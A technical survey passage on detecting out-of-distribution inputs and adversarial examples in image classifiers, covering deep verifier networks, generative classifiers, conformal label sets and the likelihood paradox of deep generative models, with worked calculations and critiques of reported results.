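The training bound is too loose to serve as the score, so the verifier uses a tighter one. It draws 100 codes z₁, …, z₁₀₀ from q(z|x), decodes each together with ŷ, and computes

log [ (1/100) Σ q(zᵢ) p(x|zᵢ, ŷ) / q(zᵢ|x) ].

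The expected value of this quantity is still a lower bound on the model's log-likelihood, and it approaches the exact value as the number of codes grows. An average of 100 positive numbers is at most the largest of them and at least a hundredth of it, so the score is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, below the value for the best code. In effect, the verifier measures how well the best of 100 codes explains the image, given the label.

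The formula uses q(z), the distribution of codes that the encoder produces over the whole training set, rather than the Gaussian p(z) one would expect. The decoder learned from these codes, and their distribution can differ a lot from the Gaussian. To estimate q(z), Che and colleagues train another network, D, to tell Gaussian samples from the encoder's codes. An ideal D outputs p(z) / (p(z) + q(z)), so q(z) = p(z) (1 − D) / D.

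A poor reconstruction lowers the log-likelihood less when p(x|z, y) has a wider spread. Che and colleagues note that VAE likelihoods usually assume a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around each value in the decoder's output. That is very wide if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An error of 0.1 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image lowers the log-likelihood by only 3072 × 0.1² / 2, or about 15 nats. An attack that shifts every value by 8 of 255 brightness steps lowers it by about a further 1.5 nats, provided the shifts are unrelated to the reconstruction error.

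This density is so blurred that the altered deer is nearly as probable as the original. The verifier can detect the altered image only if the decoder, given the label "truck", produces an image that looks much less like the photograph.

### A theorem about a perfect decoder

Che and colleagues justify the two parts of the loss with a theorem. The first part of the theorem is that the training bound, averaged over the data, is a lower bound on the average log p(x|y). The bound is tight if the encoder is expressive enough and z and y are independent given x.

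The second part, about the score, assumes that z and y are independent over the training data and that the decoder is perfect, meaning that p(x|y, z) equals q(x|y, z), the actual distribution of images with that label and code. Under these assumptions, the average of p(x|y, z) over q(z) equals the true likelihood p(x|y).

The proof is short. By the definition of conditional probability,

q(x|y, z) = q(z|x) p(x, y) / q(y, z).

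Because y and z are independent, the denominator becomes p(y) q(z), and the right-hand side becomes q(z|x) p(x|y) / q(z). Multiplying by q(z) and summing over all codes leaves p(x|y), because q(z|x) sums to one.

The result holds for any encoder that satisfies the independence condition, including one Che and colleagues mention that maps every image to zero. With that encoder, the code carries no information about the image, and the decoder has to model p(x|y) by itself. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption of a perfect decoder. Such a decoder already contains the density that the verifier is supposed to estimate, and the theorem gives no bound on the error if the decoder is slightly wrong. A decoder that always outputs a Gaussian of fixed width centered on one picture can't be perfect for photographs, because photographs that share a code and a label aren't distributed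 that way.

The theorem does establish that z and y must be independent. If they are dependent, averaging over q(z) pairs the label with codes that never occur with it, so the result is not p(x|y), even with a perfect decoder.

### Why an unfamiliar image should score low

Che and colleagues give an intuitive argument that inputs unlike the training data will score low. Nobody knows what code the encoder will produce for such an image. If the code has a low density under q(z), the q(z) term lowers the score. If the code is ordinary, then it looks like a normal input to the decoder when paired with any label, because codes and labels are independent. The decoder should then draw a normal image of class ŷ. Since the unfamiliar image is not a normal image, the reconstruction "has to be bad", and the score is again low.

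I think the argument has a gap in each half. The first half relies on D, which learned only from Gaussian samples and codes of training images. An unfamiliar image may produce a code unlike either, and D's output for that code could be anything.

The second half assumes that a bad reconstruction is worse than those of ordinary images, which set the threshold. But ordinary images also lose detail, because 128 numbers can't hold everything in 3,072. Suppose a photograph full of leaves and fur is reconstructed with an error of 0.15 per value, and an unfamiliar but smooth image with an error of 0.10. On the scale above, the first loses 35 nats and the second 15, so the unfamiliar image scores higher. We would need experiments to find out whether this happens often.

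### Results on out-of-distribution images

Che and colleagues tested the verifier with two kinds of classifier, a 100-layer DenseNet and a 34-layer ResNet. They trained these on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN and used other datasets as OOD images, among them Tiny-ImageNet (small versions of ImageNet photographs) and LSUN (photographs of scenes). With the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the OOD set, they also removed or replaced parts of the method:

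| Verifier | SVHN images rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.4% | 0.992 |
| Without the mutual-information penalty | 62.6% | 0.847 |
| With the Gaussian p(z) in place of q(z) | 95.3% | 0.967 |
| With an encoder that also receives the label | 93.7% | 0.955 |
| With Glow, a normalizing flow, in place of the autoencoder | 97.3% | 0.985 |
| With PixelCNN in place of the autoencoder | 97.0% | 0.986 |

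The penalty clearly matters most. Che and colleagues infer that the model has learned to use the label, but the penalty also removes information from the code, which could make unfamiliar images harder to reconstruct whether or not the decoder uses the label. A direct test would be to score clean images with wrong labels and measure how far the likelihood falls. The paper doesn't report this test, and in other generative models a wrong label hardly lowers the likelihood.

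The Glow result is hard to reconcile with Che and colleagues' argument for the autoencoder. They prefer it partly because flows, including those in their own experiments, tend to assign higher likelihoods to OOD images than to ordinary ones. A score that did this would have an AUROC below 0.5, but their Glow version reaches 0.985, higher than the autoencoder version with any one of its three refinements removed. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a newer type of model, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 that gave SVHN images higher likelihoods. Conditioning on the label might be part of why the Glow version does better, but Che and colleagues don't explain how it avoids the problem.

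Che and colleagues list every OOD result twice, once using OOD images for validation and once using adversarial images. The rival methods need such images to choose their settings. The verifier supposedly doesn't, and AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the verifier's two AUROC values should agree. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, they are 0.988 and 0.863. Either the researchers used the validation images to choose some other setting, such as λ, or the results vary widely between runs. The first explanation would undercut the claim that the verifier needs no examples of what it should reject.

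The other is a conflict between two reported figures. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on LSUN, the reported accuracy at the best threshold for separating ordinary from OOD images is 99.9%. Each set has 10,000 images, so that threshold must classify at least 99.8% of each set correctly. A stricter threshold that passes only 95% of ordinary images would also reject at least 99.8% of OOD images, but the reported figure is 93.7%, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.

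Even if we accept the reported results, the verifier's lead over the best rival is small in some cases. With the ResNet, the verifier had an AUROC of 0.992 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN, while a method that fits a Gaussian to each class in the classifier's internal features had 0.991.

### Adversarial examples

The verifier's advantage is larger on adversarial examples. Che and colleagues used the attacks DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the basic iterative method, which repeats small gradient steps. Across both classifiers and all three training sets, the verifier's AUROC was between 0.95 and 1.00. The Gaussian method, which they tuned on images from the simpler one-step attack, scored as low as 0.72 on DeepFool.

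These attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the verifier can look for a change that makes the classifier answer "truck" and also raises log p(x|truck). Song and colleagues' attack on their own PixelCNN failed because the gradients vanished in a very deep network, but this verifier has only four layers in the encoder and four in the decoder. The attacker can raise the score in two ways. One is to move the pixels towards the truck that the decoder produces. If the deer differs from that truck by 0.2 per value, the mismatch lowers the score by 61 nats on the scale above, and shifting every value by 8 brightness steps in the right direction reduces this penalty to 44. The other is to alter the code so that the decoder produces a truck that looks more like the deer. The published results don't show how much the second method could raise the score. For the Carlini-Wagner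 attack, Che and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner on bypassing ten detection methods, but they don't report trying to bypass their own.

### The missing test on misclassifications

Che and colleagues' main text has no experiment on misclassifications, although the method is meant to catch them and the data were available. Their DenseNet mislabelled 451 CIFAR-10 test images (4.51%) and 2,227 CIFAR-100 test images (22.27%).

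At the standard threshold, the verifier can't catch most of the classifier's errors on CIFAR-100. If the validation images are paired with the classifier's predicted labels, as the test images are, the verifier rejects only about 500 of the 10,000 test images (5%). Even if all of those were misclassified, it would still accept more than 1,700 of the 2,227 wrong predictions. A higher threshold could catch more, but each misclassified image it rejected would then count as a false alarm in the OOD measures.

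The AUROC was 0.9855 against the Carlini-Wagner attack on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, with the test set as the good cases. The DenseNet labels 77.73% of that set correctly. Even if all the correctly labelled images outranked every attacked image, the misclassified ones would have to outrank attacked images in at least 93% of pairs for the AUROC to be that high. Yet both groups consist of natural-looking pictures with wrong labels. Ordinary errors might fall on similar classes, so that the picture still fits its wrong label fairly well, or the score might react to something in the attacked images besides the label. The researchers may also have left misclassified images out of the test set, in which case the result is not evidence about them.

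### Image captions

The method doesn't require a fixed list of classes, so Che and colleagues also tried it on a network that writes image captions. Here the verifier estimates the likelihood of an image given its caption. They trained one captioner on photographs of flowers and another on photographs of birds, then tested each on the other's images and on two general image collections.

The AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.74, and at the 95% threshold, 44% to 65% of the OOD images passed. Captions can vary in far more ways than class labels, and each dataset had only about 10,000 images from which to learn p(x|y). This may explain why so many OOD images passed, even though a captioner trained only on flowers will presumably describe a bedroom as a flower, a mismatch that should be easy to detect.

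### Later verifiers

Several later detectors also feed the predicted label into a generative model, but most of them compare images instead of thresholding a likelihood. *MixDefense* (2021) reconstructs the input from its predicted label and compares the two with a network trained to judge similarity. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) conditions a PixelCNN on the predicted label and generates copies of the input, which should be poor if the label contradicts the picture. *Dual Conditioned Diffusion Models for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), on fetal ultrasound, generates an image from the input and the predicted label with a diffusion model. The score is the similarity between the classifier's internal features for the input and the generated image. *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (2026), on authenticating printed patterns, uses the reconstruction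 error of a diffusion model conditioned on a text prompt that names the printer.

Comparing images does not require an accurate density, but the result depends on how similarity is measured. Measuring it with features from the classifier under test is risky against adversarial examples, because the attack has already distorted those features.

Ding and colleagues also use a likelihood, but they compute it on an image's features rather than its pixels. They train a diffusion model on features from a pretrained network and reject an image if the likelihood of its features given the predicted class is too low. They tested this with features from a vision transformer, using ImageNet for the ordinary images and four other collections for the OOD images. Including the predicted class raised the average AUROC from 0.952 to 0.964. It also cut the share of OOD images accepted from 22.8% to 17.1%,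 at the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. With five other networks, the label added about one point or less, and a rival method did better on all five.

The label therefore helps a little with OOD images. It would probably help less with adversarial images, which Ding and colleagues didn't test. The classifier computes the predicted class directly from the features, so an attack that makes it label a deer as a truck must also move the deer's features to the truck side of the boundary. The features may then no longer show the mismatch between picture and label.

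In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025) use the joint density itself as the score. They mainly study networks that predict physical quantities, such as the later state of a fluid from its present state. They train a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, then use it to estimate log p(x, ŷ) for the network's prediction ŷ. They set the threshold 1.5 standard deviations below the median score of a small training sample, which had 32 pairs in one experiment.

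Their results are the most direct evidence that the score should include the prediction. On a mixture of fluid-flow datasets, the joint density separated large errors from small ones with an AUROC of 0.992. The marginal density p(x) showed no correlation with the errors, and the network did badly on the dataset with the highest p(x). Across five problems, the joint score's AUROC ranged from 0.81, for outlining brain tumours, to 0.999. But the outputs in these problems are large arrays of numbers, so an implausible one can lower the joint density a great deal, whereas a class label is a much smaller part of the input-output pair.

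Raonić and colleagues also support the score with a derivation. If a network's average loss is a small number ε, then the loss at a point is at most ε^α / p(x, y) for a constant α between 0 and 1, except on a set of small probability. The bound allows large errors where the density is low, but doesn't imply them. The proof assumes that p(x, y) never exceeds 1, which is true of probabilities but not of densities, which can exceed 1, and they call the relation heuristic.

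Raonić and colleagues also tried the method on CIFAR-10, with only a tenth of the usual number of trucks in the training data. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the joint likelihood. Trucks had the lowest accuracy, and cats, which the classifier got right less than 60% of the time, also received low likelihoods. This comes closer to a test on misclassifications than anything in Che and colleagues' paper, but the score doesn't measure density alone. Raonić and colleagues add the label as an extra layer of pixels and draw each pixel's label at random from the classifier's softmax probabilities. When the classifier is unsure, the layer is noisy, and the noise itself lowers the likelihood. They say the result depends partly on the classifier rarely being overconfident in a wrong label, but a successful attack can cause that overconfidence.

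## Comparing the likelihoods of all classes

A deep verifier network computes p(x|y), the likelihood of an image x given a label y, only for the predicted label. The same kind of model can compute it for every class. With ten classes this takes about ten times as long, but it also shows whether another label fits better. If a classifier labels a deer "truck", a low p(x|truck) is a reason to doubt that label, and a high p(x|deer) suggests the correct one.

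### A generative model as the classifier

Once we have the likelihoods of all classes, we no longer need a separate classifier. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma built a generative classifier on this principle and called it deep Bayes. It computes the posterior by Bayes' rule,

p(y|x) = p(x, y) / Σ_c p(x, c),

where the sum runs over all classes c. This is a softmax whose logits are the log joint densities, log p(x, c). A variational autoencoder supplies them. For each class, the classifier draws ten codes from an encoder q(z|x, y) that receives the label, and averages p(x, z, y) / q(z|x, y) over them. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma tried four versions, which differ in how the model connects image, code and label.

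They use the classifier's output in three tests:

- The marginal test rejects x if −log p(x) is above a threshold.
- The joint test rejects x if −log p(x, ŷ) is above a threshold for the class ŷ.
- The posterior test takes the posteriors of all classes as a vector and measures how far it is from the average vector for training examples of class ŷ. It rejects x if this divergence is above a threshold for the class.

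Each threshold is the mean of the score on training data plus some multiple of its standard deviation.

Setting a separate threshold for each class keeps the joint test from rejecting every prediction of a rare class. The term log p(y) shifts the scores of all examples of a class by the same amount, and the class's threshold shifts with them, so the joint test is equivalent to a test of p(x|y).

### Why the posterior needs its own test

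Li, Bradshaw and Sharma illustrate the tests with points scattered around two circles that cross, one circle for each class. The marginal test rejects points far from both circles. The joint test also rejects points that lie on one circle but have the other circle's label. Neither test rejects a point where the circles cross, because it is likely under both classes. Only the posterior shows that the label is uncertain there, because it is split about evenly between the classes.

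How well the posterior test works depends on the measure of divergence. Total variation, which for two classes is the difference between the two probabilities of a label, was better at rejecting the crossings than the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The earlier example with two bell curves, centred on −1.5 and 1.5, suggests why. Members of the class "right" have an average posterior of 0.90 for their own label. The ambiguous input x = 0 has a posterior of 0.50, so its total variation from the average is 0.40. For x = 3, which is clearly "right", the total variation is 0.10. But the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.37 for x = 0 and 0.57 for x = 3, because it becomes large when the posterior for the other label is very close to zero. About 27% of the class has a larger divergence than the ambiguous input. A Kullback-Leibler test that rejects 10% of the class therefore accepts x = 0, while a total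 variation test with the same rejection rate rejects it.

### Detection rates

The main experiments used attacks on the classifier alone, with thresholds that reject 5% of clean training images. For photographs, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma used only the airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks that each test detected, as a range over the four versions. The posterior test uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. ε is the largest change to a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

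| Data and attack | Marginal test | Joint test | Posterior test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient steps, ε = 0.1 | 34–58 | 52–69 | 90–93 |
| MNIST, gradient steps, ε = 0.3 | 84–98 | 92–99 | 91–92 |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 11–21 | 22–34 | 91–96 |
| Airplane or frog, gradient steps, ε = 0.1 | 8–14 | 8–17 | 37–44 |
| Airplane or frog, Carlini-Wagner | 3–8 | 3–9 | 26–40 |

(Carlini-Wagner has a setting that balances success against the size of the change. The table uses the middle one of five.)

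On MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner rates resemble those for the crossing circles. This attack stops when the wrong label is barely ahead, and many of the altered digits look ambiguous, such as a 4 that now resembles a 9. The marginal and joint tests accept most of the altered digits, while the posterior test rejects over 90%.

On the photographs, the marginal and joint tests have detection rates only slightly above their 5% false-alarm rate, even though a change of 0.1, or about 26 brightness steps, is visible. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma suspect the cause is the autoencoder's likelihood, which measures squared error pixel by pixel and suits natural images poorly.

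The two tests also give nearly the same results, because the joint density of the predicted label can't be far below the marginal density, as with the density hidden in an ordinary classifier. With two classes, the gap is at most 0.69 nats. A generative classifier's own joint density therefore can't reveal a mismatch between picture and label, since the predicted label is always the one that best fits the picture under the model.

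Li, Bradshaw and Sharma see an advantage in the classifier and detector sharing a model, because a separate generative model may rely on different features and miss the classifier's errors. But an attack that makes the shared model misclassify an input also makes the wrong label more probable than the right one in the detector. With a separate verifier, the attacker has to do this to both models.

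The shared model is also less accurate. On the airplanes and frogs, the generative classifiers labelled 89% to 92% of clean images correctly, compared with 96% to 97% for networks that model only the posterior. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, the two versions with reported figures stayed below 50%. A larger autoregressive model, PixelCNN++, reached 72.4%, far below the 95% of an ordinary DenseNet. A detector that requires such a classifier therefore adds many more misclassifications than it could catch.

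Li, Bradshaw and Sharma therefore also built a version that models the internal features of a trained VGG16 network instead of pixels. It was about 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the joint test detected attacks much better.

### Attackers who know about the tests

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma also attacked the classifier and detector together. On MNIST, the more the attack concentrated on evading the joint test, the less often it fooled the classifier. Their figures imply that at the balance most favourable to the attacker, of those they tried, about 22% of the digits got a wrong label and also passed the test, although they concluded that an attacker couldn't defeat both. On the airplanes and frogs, about 40% of images fooled one version and 70% another, and the joint test detected very few of them. They suspected that the attack had found a "hole" in the model, a region of high density that contains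 no real images.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-evaluated the best-performing version with its Kullback-Leibler test. They found that an attacker with full knowledge of the system could defeat the classifier and detector together nearly every time on both MNIST and the VGG-based CIFAR-10 model. They didn't concentrate on the marginal and joint tests, but only the posterior test had worked well against small changes.

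### Sets of plausible labels

The likelihoods of all classes can also serve to list every label that fits the input. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, keep a label y if the estimated likelihood p(x|y) reaches a threshold t_y:

C(x) = {y : p(x|y) ≥ t_y}.

The threshold t_y is set so that a chosen share, 1 − α, of the examples from class y keep their correct label. An input that gets no label is probably an outlier, and one that gets several is ambiguous. If an input gets only one label, that label is accepted as the prediction.

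In the two-class example with α = 0.05, the set keeps each label for exactly the inputs where the joint test accepted it. Suppose again that a separate classifier has answered "right" in all four cases:

| Input | Joint test | Label set | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, x = 1.5 | accepts | {right} | the prediction stands |
| OOD, x = 8 | rejects | empty | no class fits |
| Fooled, x = −1.5 | rejects | {left} | another class fits |
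| Ambiguous, x = 0 | accepts | {left, right} | both classes fit |

Testing p(x|ŷ) against class thresholds only checks whether the predicted label is in the set. This test rejects both the OOD and fooled inputs without distinguishing them, and it accepts the ambiguous one. The full set distinguishes all four cases using the same densities. It may still provide the correct label for a fooled input, whereas a person has to examine the OOD input.

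The set also helps detect errors that the joint test accepts. In this example, about five-eighths of the inputs that the best possible classifier gets wrong receive both labels. The rest receive only the wrong label, because they lie deep inside the other class. However, the best classifier is right on about two-thirds of all inputs that receive both labels, so treating two labels as a warning would also flag many correct predictions.

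### Why the sets use p(x|y)

One could instead build the sets from the posterior, keeping every label with p(y|x) above a threshold. Hechtlinger and colleagues object that these sets are empty for the wrong inputs. If we want 80% of inputs in the two-class example to keep their correct label, the threshold is 0.88. The ambiguous input x = 0 then gets an empty set because neither label reaches 0.88, although both are plausible, while the OOD input x = 8 gets the single label "right".

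*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) shows the effect on real data. It classifies the light spectra of exploding stars and similar events, using label sets based on softmax probabilities. With α = 0.10, 89% of ordinary spectra got a single label, but so did 77.5% of spectra from classes absent from the training data. With α = 0.20, 40% of the unfamiliar spectra got an empty set, so empty softmax sets can still be informative if the network happens to give no class a high probability on unfamiliar inputs. ASTRANet also has a separate anomaly detector.

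### The coverage guarantee

The thresholds come from conformal prediction, a method for turning any score into label sets with a guaranteed error rate. Hechtlinger and colleagues fit the density of each class on one part of the training data and set the threshold on the other part. For every class y, a new example of that class then satisfies

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose we hold out 99 deer photographs and rank them by their estimated p(x|deer). A new deer photograph from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. If we drop the label "deer" only when the new photograph is among the lowest five, we wrongly drop it 5% of the time.

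This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the new example and the held-out ones are equally likely to occur in any order, but it doesn't require an accurate density. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Since the guarantee holds within each class, it still holds if the proportions of the classes change.

But the guarantee only limits how often the correct label is left out. This helps against misclassifications, because at most a share α of ordinary inputs get a single, wrong label. It doesn't limit how many wrong labels are included with the correct one, or how many outliers get a label. Even a score that ignores the image and ranks everything at random would have the promised coverage, but its sets would be very large.

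The guarantee also covers only classes that were in the training data. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) points out that exchangeability doesn't rule out new labels at test time. If an example belongs to an unseen class, ordinary label sets can't contain the correct label. The paper develops sets intended to keep their coverage even then.

### Label sets for ImageNet

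Hechtlinger and colleagues used a trained network called Xception to turn each ImageNet image into 2,048 features. They then estimated the density of these features, rather than of pixels, separately for each of the 1,000 classes. Although each estimate used only images of its own class, choosing the class with the highest likelihood gave the right answer 72% of the time, compared with 79% for Xception itself.

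With α = 0.01, all 100 images of random noise received an empty set, but noise is an easy case. Eleven paintings by Jackson Pollock also received empty sets, but at α = 0.5. Inception-v4, an ordinary network, gave seven of the paintings a label such as "spider web" or "poncho" with a probability above 50%.

At α = 0.5, about a quarter of ordinary ImageNet images also received an empty set, and the average set had 2.7 labels. This setting removed the correct label from half of the ordinary images, yet many sets contained several incorrect labels. Both problems suggest that the estimated densities separate the classes poorly. At α = 0.7, a photograph of an alp among the first 20 validation images got the single label "ski", and one of a cradle got "sleeping bag".

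### Variation that has nothing to do with the class

Even exact densities can produce needlessly large label sets. In *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, Guan and Tibshirani (2019) give an example with ten coordinates, where the first separates two classes well and the other nine have the same distribution in both. Many inputs still receive both labels.

Suppose class 1 follows a standard bell curve in each of ten coordinates. Its density depends only on the squared distance from the centre, and 95% of its members have a squared distance below 18.3. A member of class 2 with a first coordinate of 3 gets 9 from that coordinate. The other nine add 9 on average, for a total of about 18, so the test for class 1 accepts more than half of such inputs. A test on the first coordinate alone would reject them all, because 3 is well outside the central 95% of a standard bell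 curve. Pixels that vary for reasons unrelated to the class could keep the test from detecting a wrong label in the same way.

Guan and Tibshirani treat the choice of score as an optimisation problem. They look for the smallest sets that satisfy the coverage guarantee, with an average size weighted by some function μ(x):

minimise ∫ |C(x)| μ(x) dx.

The solution keeps label k if the ratio p(x|k) / μ(x) is high enough. If μ is constant, the ratio is proportional to the likelihood p(x|k). If μ is the training density p(x), the ratio is the posterior p(k|x), up to a constant for each class. Guan and Tibshirani instead set μ to p_test(x), the density of the inputs that arrive after deployment, which may include outliers. This choice minimises the average number of wrong labels kept on those inputs, counting every label kept for an outlier as wrong.

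For each class, BCOPS trains an ordinary classifier to tell training examples of that class from unlabelled deployment inputs, without estimating either density. The classifier's output estimates p(x|k) / (p(x|k) + p_test(x)), which ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio p(x|k) / p_test(x). Coordinates with the same distribution in both groups cancel out.

Guan and Tibshirani compared the three choices on a version of the ten-coordinate example in which a third of the test inputs were outliers. All three sets had about 95% coverage:

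| Score | Outliers with an empty set | Ordinary inputs with only the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, p(x\|k) | 46% | 57% |
| Posterior, p(x\|k) / p(x) | 20% | 94% |
| BCOPS, p(x\|k) / p_test(x) | 84% | 95% |

They also trained on the MNIST digits 0 to 5 and tested on all ten digits. BCOPS was best at rejecting the unseen digits, and the posterior was slightly better on the familiar ones. The likelihood was worst on both, even though it is supposed to be good at rejecting unfamiliar inputs.

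BCOPS needs a batch of unlabelled inputs that already contains the kind of outlier it is meant to reject. This requirement is reasonable for a hospital that classifies a month's scans together, but it means BCOPS doesn't help with the first OOD image of a new kind.

A newer method, *MMDCP* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), avoids both density estimation and the extra classifiers. It scores an input by its squared distance from the mean of each class, after dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation in that class. Within a class, this distance ranks inputs exactly as a bell-curve density with independent coordinates would. The score would therefore also give both labels to many inputs in the ten-coordinate example, even though Lin and colleagues criticise density-based sets for ignoring comparisons between classes. Their exact guarantee holds only if the true means and variances are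 known. With estimated values the scores are no longer exchangeable, although they prove that the difference shrinks as the data grow.

### Attacks on label sets

The argument behind the guarantee fails for adversarial examples. The attacker chose the altered deer photograph for its effect on the system, so the photograph is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of deer. According to *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), imperceptible changes can drastically reduce how often the sets contain the correct label.

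Hechtlinger and colleagues tested their sets, with α = 0.25, on 200 ImageNet images altered by standard attacks that targeted a ResNet but not the sets themselves. After DeepFool, which makes very small changes, the sets contained the correct label for 77% of images and the attacker's wrong label for 68%, so at least 45% contained both. A check of the predicted label alone would have accepted the 68%, whereas the full sets mark many of those images as ambiguous. After a targeted attack with repeated gradient steps, 43% of the sets contained the correct label, 25.5% contained the wrong one, and many were empty.

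Later work restores a guarantee for changes of limited size. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) describes the usual approach, which is to enlarge the set for an altered image until it includes every label in the set for the clean original. Since the system never sees the original, it has to allow for the worst change within the limit. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, instead attack the held-out examples before setting the threshold. They find that coverage changes steadily with the attack's strength, so a developer can choose one that keeps coverage near the target over a range of later attacks.

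These guarantees ensure that the correct label usually stays in the set, but the attacker's label can be in it too. An altered image of a deer might get the set {deer, truck}, and so might a blurry photograph. Enlarging the sets also makes empty ones rarer, so protection against adversarial examples can make OOD inputs harder to detect.

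## Why low likelihood does not identify an out-of-distribution input

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow, a variational autoencoder and a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles. All three models gave SVHN's photographs of house numbers higher likelihoods than they gave CIFAR-10's own images. A good model of CIFAR-10 should give the house numbers a low marginal density, p(x), because they look nothing like animals or vehicles.

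### The likelihood paradox

The flow was a version of Glow. The table gives its average negative log-likelihood in bits, divided by the number of values in an image, so a lower figure means a more probable image. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Training data | Test images | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
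| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

The gap in log-likelihood between CIFAR-10 and SVHN adds up to about 2,290 nats over the 3,072 values of a colour image. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods is shifted upwards, so a few extreme images don't explain the gap. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per value. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows left the gap almost unchanged. But the effect runs in only one direction, since a flow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than SVHN images.

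Nalisnick and colleagues trace the gap to the variance of the data. Near an image x₀, they approximate log p(x) by a quadratic. If both datasets have the mean x₀, the linear terms cancel, which leaves

E_SVHN[log p(x)] − E_CIFAR[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)],

where ∇² is the matrix of second derivatives, Σ is a covariance matrix and Tr adds up the diagonal. If log p(x) curves downwards around the mean, the dataset with less spread gets the higher average. The means of SVHN and CIFAR-10 are roughly equal, though they differ by up to 38 brightness steps for some values. SVHN varies less in all three colour channels, with variances of 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 on the paper's scale against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For a simplified Glow that stretches space equally for every image, these figures make the right-hand side positive whatever the trained parameters are. The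 explanation also implies that moving pixel values towards mid-grey should raise an image's likelihood, and it did for both datasets.

Outliers can have higher likelihoods than ordinary samples even under a model that matches the training distribution exactly. Suppose the training data have 3,072 independent coordinates, each following a standard normal distribution, and the outliers have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.9. Under the training density, the outliers' average log-density is 3072 × (1 − 0.81) / 2, or 292 nats, higher than that of ordinary samples. The log-density of ordinary samples has a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so practically every outlier has a higher likelihood than practically every ordinary sample.

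Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use an identity from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem that separates the causes. For training distribution P, outlier distribution Q and model p,

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P).

The entropy H is a distribution's average negative log-density under itself, and is higher for more varied data. In the bell-curve example, the first term is 32 nats, the second is zero because the model is exact, and the entropies contribute −324, for a total of −292 nats. Better training can only shrink the second term. If the outliers are much simpler than the training data, the entropy difference can outweigh the other two terms.

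### Typical samples and the densest point

In the same 3,072-dimensional bell curve, density is highest at the centre, where the log-density is 1,536 nats above that of an average sample. Yet nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre, close to √3072, or 55.4, because there is far more volume at that distance. Between 50 and 55.4 units, the log-density falls by 286 nats, but the log-volume of a thin shell of fixed thickness rises by about 316, so the outer shell contains about e³⁰ times as many samples.

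Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that something similar happens with images. Their flow model for FashionMNIST gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, but they never saw the model generate one. They therefore propose rejecting inputs outside the typical set, which contains the inputs for which −log p(x) is within some ε of the entropy. This test rejects inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density.

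Their test works on a batch of M inputs. It averages −log p(x) over the batch and rejects the batch if this average differs from the training-set average by more than ε. To set ε, they draw many batches of size M from ordinary validation data and take the distance that 99% of them stay within. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms.

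A verifier has to judge one prediction at a time, so testing in batches of ten is little help. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) applied the test to single images, using a newer kind of flow trained on CIFAR-10. The test's AUROC was 0.790 against SVHN, compared with 0.105 for the plain likelihood. Against CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, it was 0.421, which is worse than guessing. The test ranked CIFAR-10's own images with plain backgrounds as the most unusual inputs.

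Larger batches don't always help either. Glow trained on CelebA assigned CIFAR-10 images almost exactly the same distribution of likelihoods as the faces, and Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that no threshold could reliably reject one set without the other. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only about 20% of 150-image batches from CIFAR-100.

Li and colleagues object that whether an input is typical depends on which feature we measure. The centre of the bell curve has an atypical distance from the centre, but the average of its coordinates is typical, because that average should be near zero. The point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 is exactly √3072 from the centre, which is a typical distance. A typicality test that measures distance therefore accepts it, although the average of its coordinates is 55 standard deviations too high.

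### Density depends on the coordinates

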